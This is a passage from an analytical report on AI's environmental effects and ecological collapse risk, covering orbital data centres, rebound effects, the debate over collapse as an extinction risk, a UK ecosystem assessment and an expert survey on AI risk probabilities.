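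In recycling plants, AI-controlled robots mostly do the final sorting. Operators can set them to work faster or more accurately, but faster sorting leaves more contamination, which makes the material less useful. One researcher's team trained a model at one plant, and it failed at another nearby. No regulation sets a minimum accuracy, but buyers send back loads that are too dirty, which is a fairly effective check. An expert who works for a robotics company feared that manufacturers would add recycled material to the new material they already use and make more products. It is hard to see how these problems could threaten the biosphere's life-support functions.

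### How a cleaner car can raise emissions

Driverless cars have the best numbers for showing how a rebound effect can turn a saving into an increase. Combining the 21 per cent cut in operating emissions that Pérez-Ortiz cites with the 2 to 47 per cent increase in driving gives:

operating emissions compared with an ordinary car = 0.79 × (1 + extra travel)

| Extra travel | Calculation | Change in operating emissions |
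|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.79 × 1.02 = 0.81 | 19% lower |
| 15% | 0.79 × 1.15 = 0.91 | 9% lower |
| 27% | 0.79 × 1.27 = 1.00 | None |
| 47% | 0.79 × 1.47 = 1.16 | 16% higher |

The saving disappears if people drive about 27 per cent more, or after a smaller increase if the total includes manufacturing. As an invented example, suppose that making an electric car causes 40 units of emissions, driving it over its lifetime causes 60, and the sensors and computers for automation add 5. The saving cuts driving emissions to 47.4 units, so the total falls from 100 to 92.4. Driving 16 per cent more would cancel that reduction, and driving 33 per cent more would bring the total to 108, which matches the 8 per cent increase that Pérez-Ortiz cites for driverless electric cars over their whole life.

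Whether the result is positive or negative therefore depends on how much more people travel, which is the least certain estimate. The travel estimates date from 2019, when hardly anyone could use a driverless car, and they come from two lines of research that were not designed to be combined. A tax on each kilometre driven could keep the extra travel below the break-even point.

Schön and colleagues cite Meta's finding that its electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. Demand might have grown without the gains, so it is unclear from this case how much of the growth they caused.

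### Data centres in orbit

The largest proposed change to AI's direct footprint would be in orbit. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that licenses radio frequencies, approved SpaceX's request to launch a million satellites that would work as data centres, though the full million may never exist. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX has to launch only one by November 2033, but half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

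The FCC ruled that environmental effects were outside its jurisdiction. Morgan Lewis's *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) describes an earlier petition for a pause and a review of the combined effects of launches and re-entries. SpaceX (2026) calls orbit the most environmentally responsible way to meet demand for AI and has promised to work with federal agencies to study the atmospheric effects.

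SpaceX has a point about electricity, since satellites can run on constant sunlight. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) estimates that launching a 10-kilogram computing unit on a future Starship rocket would emit about 330 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Running the same unit on the ground with gas power would emit about 8,000 kilograms a year.

That comparison counts only the carbon dioxide from burning the fuel, which implies about 3,300 tonnes per launch for a 100-tonne load. *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* quotes a much higher figure from Andrew Wilson, a space sustainability researcher, who puts each launch at the equivalent of 76,000 tonnes. The article also cites an estimate of up to 15,300 launches a year. Together, these figures imply up to 1.2 billion tonnes a year, several times what all data centres emit now. Whether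 orbit is cleaner depends mostly on the effects of other emissions, such as the soot that rockets leave high in the atmosphere.

Satellites also burn up when they fall back to Earth, and their aluminium turns into fine particles of aluminium oxide (alumina). Scientists have already found spacecraft metals in about 10 per cent of the sulphuric acid droplets in the stratosphere, according to EngineerIT's *Elon Musk is planning to build a solar data centre in space*. The consequences are much less certain. *Within 15 years, plummeting satellites could release enough aluminum to alter winds* (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, 2025) describes a model in which 10,000 tonnes of alumina a year warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by about 1.5 °C and slowed winds around the South Pole by 10 per cent.

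In the model, these changes weakened the ozone hole. But Maloney, Portmann and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Modeling the atmospheric transport and possible radiative impact of alumina aerosols* that the model leaves out the particles' reactions with gases in the stratosphere. Alumina can help to destroy ozone, so the model can't show whether the ozone layer would gain or lose ozone overall.

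*SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* estimates that SpaceX would retire 200,000 satellites a year. About 40,000 of them would definitely burn up, and the company might move the rest further from Earth. Each satellite would weigh between 1.2 tonnes, the figure in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere* (2026), and 7.5 tonnes, the highest published estimate. About 12 per cent of a satellite's mass becomes alumina, judging by the example in AGU's *Satellite “megaconstellations” may jeopardize recovery of ozone hole*. At that rate, the 40,000 satellites alone would produce roughly 6,000 to 36,000 tonnes of alumina a year, compared with the modelled 10,000 tonnes.

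| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites that burn up each year | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Mass of each satellite | 1.2 tonnes | 7.5 tonnes |
| Alumina released each year | About 6,000 tonnes | 180,000 tonnes |

The high estimate is 18 times what NOAA modelled, and nobody knows whether the effects would grow in proportion. The ozone layer is one of only two planetary boundaries in the safe zone, so damage to it would be a serious setback. But the build-up would take years, scientists could measure it, and one government could halt most of the launches.

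### What AI could save

In the review of 1,291 studies, 82 per cent of the environmental studies portray AI's effects as positive and 8 per cent as negative. The positive share is 92 per cent for studies of particular applications and 53 per cent for studies of system-wide effects. Many of the application studies test tools designed to help the environment, and they often end before customers have had time to respond to lower costs. Counting these studies therefore can't show whether AI does more good than harm overall.

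The International Energy Agency calculated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, several times what data centres emit. Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in power, transport and food. Both figures depend on companies and governments choosing to use AI this way.

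The oil industry could cancel much of that saving. Burning a barrel of oil produces about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If AI raised world oil consumption by about 9 million barrels a day, or 9 per cent, the extra emissions would cancel the agency's entire saving of 1.4 billion tonnes. AI alone is unlikely to cause a rise that large, but the saving is just as hypothetical.

Some benefits of AI are already supported by results. In 2023 Google and American Airlines used AI forecasts to help pilots avoid air where planes leave contrails, which trap heat. Over 70 test flights, the pilots cut contrails by 54 per cent. In 2024 Fernando Paolo and colleagues used AI to detect ships in satellite images and found that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Detecting these vessels can help coastguards enforce fishing bans, though it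 doesn't protect fish by itself.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal*, modelled systems that use data centres' waste heat to help pull carbon dioxide from the air. They found that by 2030, with cleaner electricity, data centres in several American states could remove more carbon dioxide than their operations emit. This is only a model, and somebody would have to pay for the equipment.

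### Telling ordinary damage from the start of a catastrophe

None of the measured harm is close to catastrophic. Large industries have long caused problems like turbine pollution and hotter streets, and existing agencies can limit them. Increased oil and gas production is the most plausible route to global damage, because even a modest rise would affect the whole climate, but the evidence that AI is causing one comes mostly from interviews.

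Researchers could improve that evidence by comparing companies that adopt AI with similar ones that don't. Fishing would be a good place to start because it already has a baseline. Maria Palomares and Daniel Pauly found in 2019 that technology typically raises a vessel's power to catch fish by 2 to 4 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, catching power doubles in about 23 years, which gives regulators time to lower quotas. If the catching power of boats with AI grew by 15 per cent a year, it would double in five years, and a regulator relying on slow surveys of fish stocks could act too late.

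Faster extraction would still be an ordinary environmental problem as long as governments could tighten the limits on it. It would be more worrying if the economy's use of resources rose without a matching rise in what people consume, as it does in the production web and the farmland story. Data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, mostly to provide services that people or their employers want. If mining and energy use kept climbing while households bought no more than before, and data centre or solar companies regularly outbid farmers for land even as food prices rose, machines would be starting to compete with people for resources both need. Governments already collect most of the figures needed to detect this in their national accounts and land registries.

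## How severe ecological collapse would be, and what experts estimate

AI could do serious damage to ecosystems without killing many people, so the case for worrying depends partly on what an ecological collapse would do to humanity. Researchers disagree about this even leaving AI aside. Some think a collapse could contribute to human extinction, while others expect a series of regional disasters that most people would survive.

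### The case that collapse could help to end humanity

Kemp, who studies how societies collapse, writes in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023) that nobody knows whether ecological damage could lead to human extinction. Kemp adds that the same is true of every other suspected cause of extinction, and that ecological crises have one of the more worrying track records. Global warming probably played a central part in most, and perhaps all, of the Earth's five mass extinctions.

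Part of Kemp's case rests on tail risks, outcomes that are unlikely but very bad. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, estimates that doubling the greenhouse gases in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C. Kemp puts the chance of 4.5 °C or more at 18 per cent. That looks rather high, because splitting the probability outside the panel's range evenly above and below it gives only about a 17 per cent chance of exceeding 4 °C. But a smaller chance would still matter, because one analysis Kemp cites found that 5.2 °C of warming would probably cause a mass extinction, even without other human pressure. In one simple model, low clouds break up at high carbon dioxide levels, which adds about 8 °C of further warming.

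Scientists have also studied the worst cases the least. In a *Nature* survey, more than 60 per cent of IPCC authors expected at least 3 °C of warming by 2100, but fewer than a tenth of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports are that high.

Kemp also expects damage to spread. Six of 16 large parts of the climate system, including the Greenland ice sheet, are highly likely to pass their tipping points at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming, and could help trigger others. Human societies can then make things worse. Droughts and small shifts in climate seem to have contributed to the fall of dozens of kingdoms and empires. The Maya city of Caracol came through one drought with few signs of trouble, but a similar drought coincided with a lasting crisis. The main difference seems to be that war and inequality had already weakened the city by then. These cases are good evidence that a bad climate can help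 bring down a state, but weak evidence about extinction, since people outlived every one of those states.

To illustrate how crises could combine to cause extinction, Kemp imagines a world that has warmed by 4 °C by 2075, partly because AI used more energy than expected. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This angers other countries, AI-made fakes stir up unrest, and a nuclear war breaks out. The war stops the spraying, so the suppressed warming arrives within decades. Fish stocks have already declined, new diseases spread, and an altered smallpox virus escapes from an abandoned laboratory. The last survivor dies in New Zealand. Kemp calls the story speculative, and its probability must be tiny because so many things have to go wrong.

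### The case that it would not

*Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* makes the opposing case. It was published by EcoResilience Initiative, a group that looks for the best ways to protect biodiversity and so has no obvious reason to play down the danger. The group considers three ways that ecological damage could kill everyone: people run out of a vital resource, too few species survive to do an essential job, or one collapse sets off another until little is left.

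The group argues that farmers can keep growing crops on poor soil with fertiliser and irrigation, that phosphorus supplies will last about 1,000 years, and that cities can recycle and desalinate water. These methods cost more, but people would switch to them as shortages began.

On species, the group estimates that each basic service, such as making nitrogen available to plants, needs only about 1 to 20 species. It adds these up for one biome, a broad type of habitat, and multiplies by the number of biomes:

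low estimate: 88 species × 85 biomes = 7,480 species

high estimate: 163 species × 500 biomes = 81,500 species

Even the high figure is less than 1 per cent of all species, and the group calculates that losing the other 99 per cent would take thousands of years at present extinction rates. It admits that the list of services is incomplete and leaves out species that the listed ones depend on. A larger problem is that a species can stop being useful long before it dies out. An orchard needs many bees, and a few surviving colonies in a nature reserve would not pollinate it. The average size of monitored wildlife populations fell by 73 per cent between 1970 and 2020, a decline that barely shows up in extinction rates.

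To see whether ecological collapse spreads, the group looked at places where people or volcanoes had destroyed nearly everything, including forests in Vietnam that American forces sprayed with the herbicide Agent Orange. Neighbouring ecosystems did not collapse, and the ruined areas tended to recover in 40 to 80 years. The group also searched for the worst known cases of ecosystems changing state, such as kelp forests that sea urchins stripped bare after starfish died off. It found six, and none caused neighbouring ecosystems to collapse.

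### Where the two sides differ

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Both think it very unlikely that ecological damage alone would kill everyone, and Kemp considers it improbable that people could wipe out all life on Earth.

Some of the dispute is about how many survivors are enough. EcoResilience Initiative estimates how many species "a handful of humans" would need. A planet that could feed only 100 million people would easily meet that standard, even though about 8 billion people would have died. The group also concludes that civilisation is safe, but its species estimate can't support that conclusion.

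They also disagree about whether collapse spreads. The record of local disasters supports EcoResilience Initiative's view, but those places recovered with healthy land around them to supply seeds and animals. If many regions failed together, there would be no such supply. Warming puts pressure on every region at once, and the group accepts that spreading collapse seems more common when the climate changes. Kemp's evidence for global cascades is mostly recent modelling, so neither side has a good test of whether collapse would spread globally.

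The premise about food has the most evidence. EcoResilience Initiative cites the Netherlands, which has lost most of its natural biodiversity and is among the richest countries in Europe, but the Dutch can import food and the world as a whole can't. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) gives a better example. In 2010, heat, drought and fire destroyed 17 per cent of Russia's wheat harvest. Russia banned exports, world prices rose sharply, and poverty and unrest increased as far away as Mozambique. Farmers elsewhere still grew enough to prevent a global famine. This suggests that the food system can absorb one large harvest failure, but that governments may respond in ways that spread the harm. It provides little evidence about what would happen if several harvests failed in the same year.

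EcoResilience Initiative expects warming to stop at 3 or 4 °C because governments would find it cheap and easy to cool the planet artificially. Kemp also thinks they would probably do it, but sees a new danger in the spraying it requires. A war or pandemic could interrupt the spraying, and decades of warming would then arrive in a few years. Nobody has tried artificial cooling on a large scale. The disagreement is about whether governments could keep a programme going through every crisis for a century or more, which few institutions have done.

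### Official assessments

The UK government published its assessment in January 2026, after a freedom of information request. It identifies the regions whose collapse would matter most to Britain and gives each a date from which collapse is a "realistic possibility", a term British intelligence uses for a chance of roughly 40 to 50 per cent.

| Ecosystem | Collapse could start from | Time the change would take | Confidence |
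|---|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs, South East Asia | 2030 | 10 years | Medium |
| Himalayas | 2030 | 50 to 1,000 years | Medium |
| Northern forests, Russia and Canada | 2030 | 40 to 100 years | Low |
| Mangroves, South East Asia | 2050 | Uncertain | Medium |
| Amazon rainforest | 2050 | 50 to 100 years | Low |
| Congo Basin | 2050 | Uncertain | Low |

The third column matters as much as the second. If the Amazon began to turn into savannah in 2050, the change would finish between 2100 and 2150. Governments would have time to adapt but might be unable to reverse the change. The assessment puts the Amazon's threshold at 20 to 25 per cent deforestation, combined with warming and fires, and deforestation has reached 17 per cent.

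The assessment's most quoted judgement, rated "high confidence", is that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse. But its explanation of the ratings gives high confidence only to the finding that these ecosystems are degrading, and low confidence to the timing and pathways of collapse. The UK government also describes the assessment as a reasonable worst case and "not a scientific report". Sarah Redicker, an environmental social scientist, made the same point to MPs in the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), and wanted to see the scientific evidence for some of the stronger claims. Mary Creagh, an environment minister, said in Parliament that the assessment does not make predictions (Hansard, *Global Biodiversity Loss and Ecosystem Collapse*, 2026). Ares, Morter and Bolton report in *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (2026)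 that environmental, farming and security organisations welcomed the assessment, though some had concerns about its method.

The published version does not estimate deaths or discuss extinction. It focuses mainly on food. Britain imports 40 per cent of its food, and the assessment rates it unlikely that the country could stay food-secure if collapse led nations to compete for supplies, unless it first made its food system much more resilient. The assessment also forecasts more migration and conflict, with moderate confidence. The government has not released the full version, and the MPs on the committee hadn't seen it by the May hearing. One of them cited press reports that the full version covers the risk of a nuclear incident between China, India and Pakistan as Himalayan rivers decline.

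The published version mentions AI only as a technology that might help with food production. That is a real omission if AI-driven industry could speed up the damage, but the work was an assessment of ecosystems and didn't need to divide the blame among technologies.

The Global Challenges Foundation goes further in its 2026 report, warning that crossing several thresholds could bring rapid collapse to most of the world's ecosystems. The report cites a 2011 paper for this and gives no probability. A more useful figure in the report is that countries have met only about a tenth of the hundreds of global environmental targets they have agreed to. That record is a reason to doubt EcoResilience Initiative's expectation that people will step in when the species that feed them are in danger, though governments may try harder to prevent famine than to meet a distant target.

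### Direct causes and contributing factors

A direct cause of extinction kills everyone by itself. A contributing factor makes another disaster more likely, or makes it harder to recover from. Kemp argues that asking whether ecological breakdown is an existential risk is misleading because no single hazard is likely to end humanity alone. A contributing factor can still account for most of the danger, as a simple calculation shows:

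chance of extinction = chance of a nuclear war × chance that the survivors never recover

Suppose that in a healthy world the chance of such a war this century is 10 per cent, and that if it happens, the chance that its survivors die out is 2 per cent (all the numbers here are invented). The chance of extinction is then 0.2 per cent. Now suppose ecological collapse doubles the chance of war to 20 per cent, because states fight over water and farmland, and raises the chance that survivors die out to 5 per cent, because they have less to eat. The chance of extinction is then 1 per cent, five times as high, even though the collapse would not have killed everyone without a war.

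EcoResilience Initiative acknowledges this kind of effect but considers it small. It thinks only a war, a bioweapon or extreme climate change could bring the world to the point where ecological collapse killed the remaining people. This is a good argument against the claim that collapse would be the main cause of death, but it is weaker against the worry that a much milder decline could help start such a war.

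AI's contribution is smaller still, because it causes only part of the ecological damage. If AI raised the chance of the collapse in this example by 5 percentage points, it would add 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 percentage points to the chance of extinction, or one in 2,500. That is about 3 million expected deaths among people alive today. But if the collapse killed 100 million people through hunger without causing extinction, the same 5 points would add 5 million expected deaths. AI's effect on the biosphere could therefore deserve attention even if EcoResilience Initiative is right about extinction.

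Food reserves and arms control would reduce the toll whatever caused the damage. AI also directly affects food supplies and the risk of war, for better and worse. In Kemp's story, it spreads disinformation before the war, but it could also help scientists breed heat-tolerant crops.

Much of this doesn't apply to Critch and Tsimerman's farmland scenario. EcoResilience Initiative's reassurance depends on people noticing the danger and looking after the species and land they need. In the scenario, people no longer have the power to do so, even if plenty of fertile soil and useful species remain.

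### What AI experts estimate

Most of the evidence on ecological collapse leaves AI out, and a large survey of AI experts could help fill that gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries, led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

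The survey covered the 24 types of risk in Slattery and colleagues' database. Experts considered the next five years and, for each risk they felt qualified to judge, divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming "business as usual" and once assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

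| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers | 68 | 17% | 7% |

Environmental harm was one of five risks whose estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 per cent even with pragmatic efforts to prevent it. Another of the five, inequality and unemployment, was at 11 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that environmental harm from AI is nearly as likely to be catastrophic as AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and equally likely once people make pragmatic efforts to prevent both. That would strongly support adding environmental harm to company safety frameworks.

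### Which threshold drives the answer?

In this survey, Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe across ten areas of harm, and an event could qualify without killing anyone. The three most relevant definitions here are more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or more, and ecological damage ranging from "continental-scale devastation" to global collapse. These are very different events. Hurricane Katrina would meet the financial definition, with about $125 billion of damage in 2005, but it killed fewer than 2,000 people.

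The money threshold is by far the easiest to reach. If data centres cause half a per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, they emit about 200 million tonnes a year, or a billion tonnes over five years. At $100 of harm per tonne, the damage reaches $100 billion. Kemp cites estimates that the health effects of fossil fuels alone could justify a carbon price of $50 to $380 a tonne. By that reckoning, data centres could plausibly cause a "catastrophe" by 2030 at their current rate of emissions, although a strict respondent would exclude harm that occurs after that date.

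The threshold of a million deaths would be much harder to reach. Kemp also cites a high estimate that particles from burning fossil fuels caused 10.2 million deaths in 2012. If data centres were responsible for half a per cent of that, they would cause about 51,000 deaths a year, or 255,000 over five years. Even if their share were twice as large from the start, the total would be only about half a million, which would count as "severe" on the survey's scale.

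Continental devastation by September 2030, when the survey's five years end, is even less plausible. In the UK government's worst case, the first ecosystems begin to collapse only from 2030, and most would take decades. If the 34 experts had this threshold in mind, a 17 per cent chance that AI would cause such damage by then would be very hard to defend.

The survey didn't record which threshold each expert had in mind, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. One participant complained about the same problem in the section on jobs, noting that if a million software engineers on $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as "catastrophic" even in a future that was good for most people. The scale also has a gap between "severe" losses, which stop at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which start at $100 billion,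 so anyone who expected $50 billion of damage had to round up or down.

Financial losses therefore probably account for much of the 17 per cent. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adds that most risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is surely right for a million deaths, but $100 billion is about a tenth of a per cent of one year's world output, and societies accept losses of that size from many useful industries.

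### What the experts were rating

The definition of environmental harm is also much narrower than biosphere disruption. The description shown to experts covered harm from developing and running AI systems, "such as through energy consumption of data centers" or the materials and carbon footprint of hardware. The words "such as" allow for other effects, but the published comments are mostly about electricity, water and land for data centres and don't discuss AI-driven farming, mining or fishing.

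The aquifer case has no clear place in the survey, because the harm comes from how farmers use the AI, not from running it. An expert worried about the farmland story might have recorded that concern under concentration of power or competition between developers, and one worried about an AI-designed microbe might have used dangerous capabilities. Adding up the figures under those headings would not produce the missing estimate, since each heading covers many other dangers.

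The respondents were specialists in AI risk, who qualified through their work on AI and did not need to know any ecology. Only 34 of the 272 claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any of the 24 risks. People who choose to study a danger may also worry about it more than others. When all 272 could pick up to three top concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 per cent, and environmental harm was not in the top five.

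With only 34 environmental experts, a few high estimates can raise the average considerably. If, hypothetically, thirty said 10 per cent and four said 70 per cent, the average would be 17 per cent. The average for weapons and cyberattacks, based on 84 experts, has a statistical uncertainty range of 15 to 27.5 per cent. If the environmental experts disagreed to a similar extent, their range would be roughly 7 to 27 per cent. Their comments differ widely. One considered the environmental risk already severe without AI and thought AI added significantly to it, while another expected only minor or moderate harm from well-run companies.

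A further reason to discount the absolute numbers is that all 24 risks, including people's exposure to toxic content, received more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts. Saeri and colleagues warn that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments that counted only disasters with about 800 million deaths or more produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, though much of that difference comes from the stricter definition of catastrophe.

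The equal scores of 12 per cent for environmental harm and for weapons and cyberattacks therefore don't mean the two are equally dangerous. A released pathogen could kill a million people within the survey's five years, while data centres could meet the definition through costs spread thinly across the world. A government dividing its budget between them would need to know how many deaths the experts expected from each, and the survey had no separate question about that.
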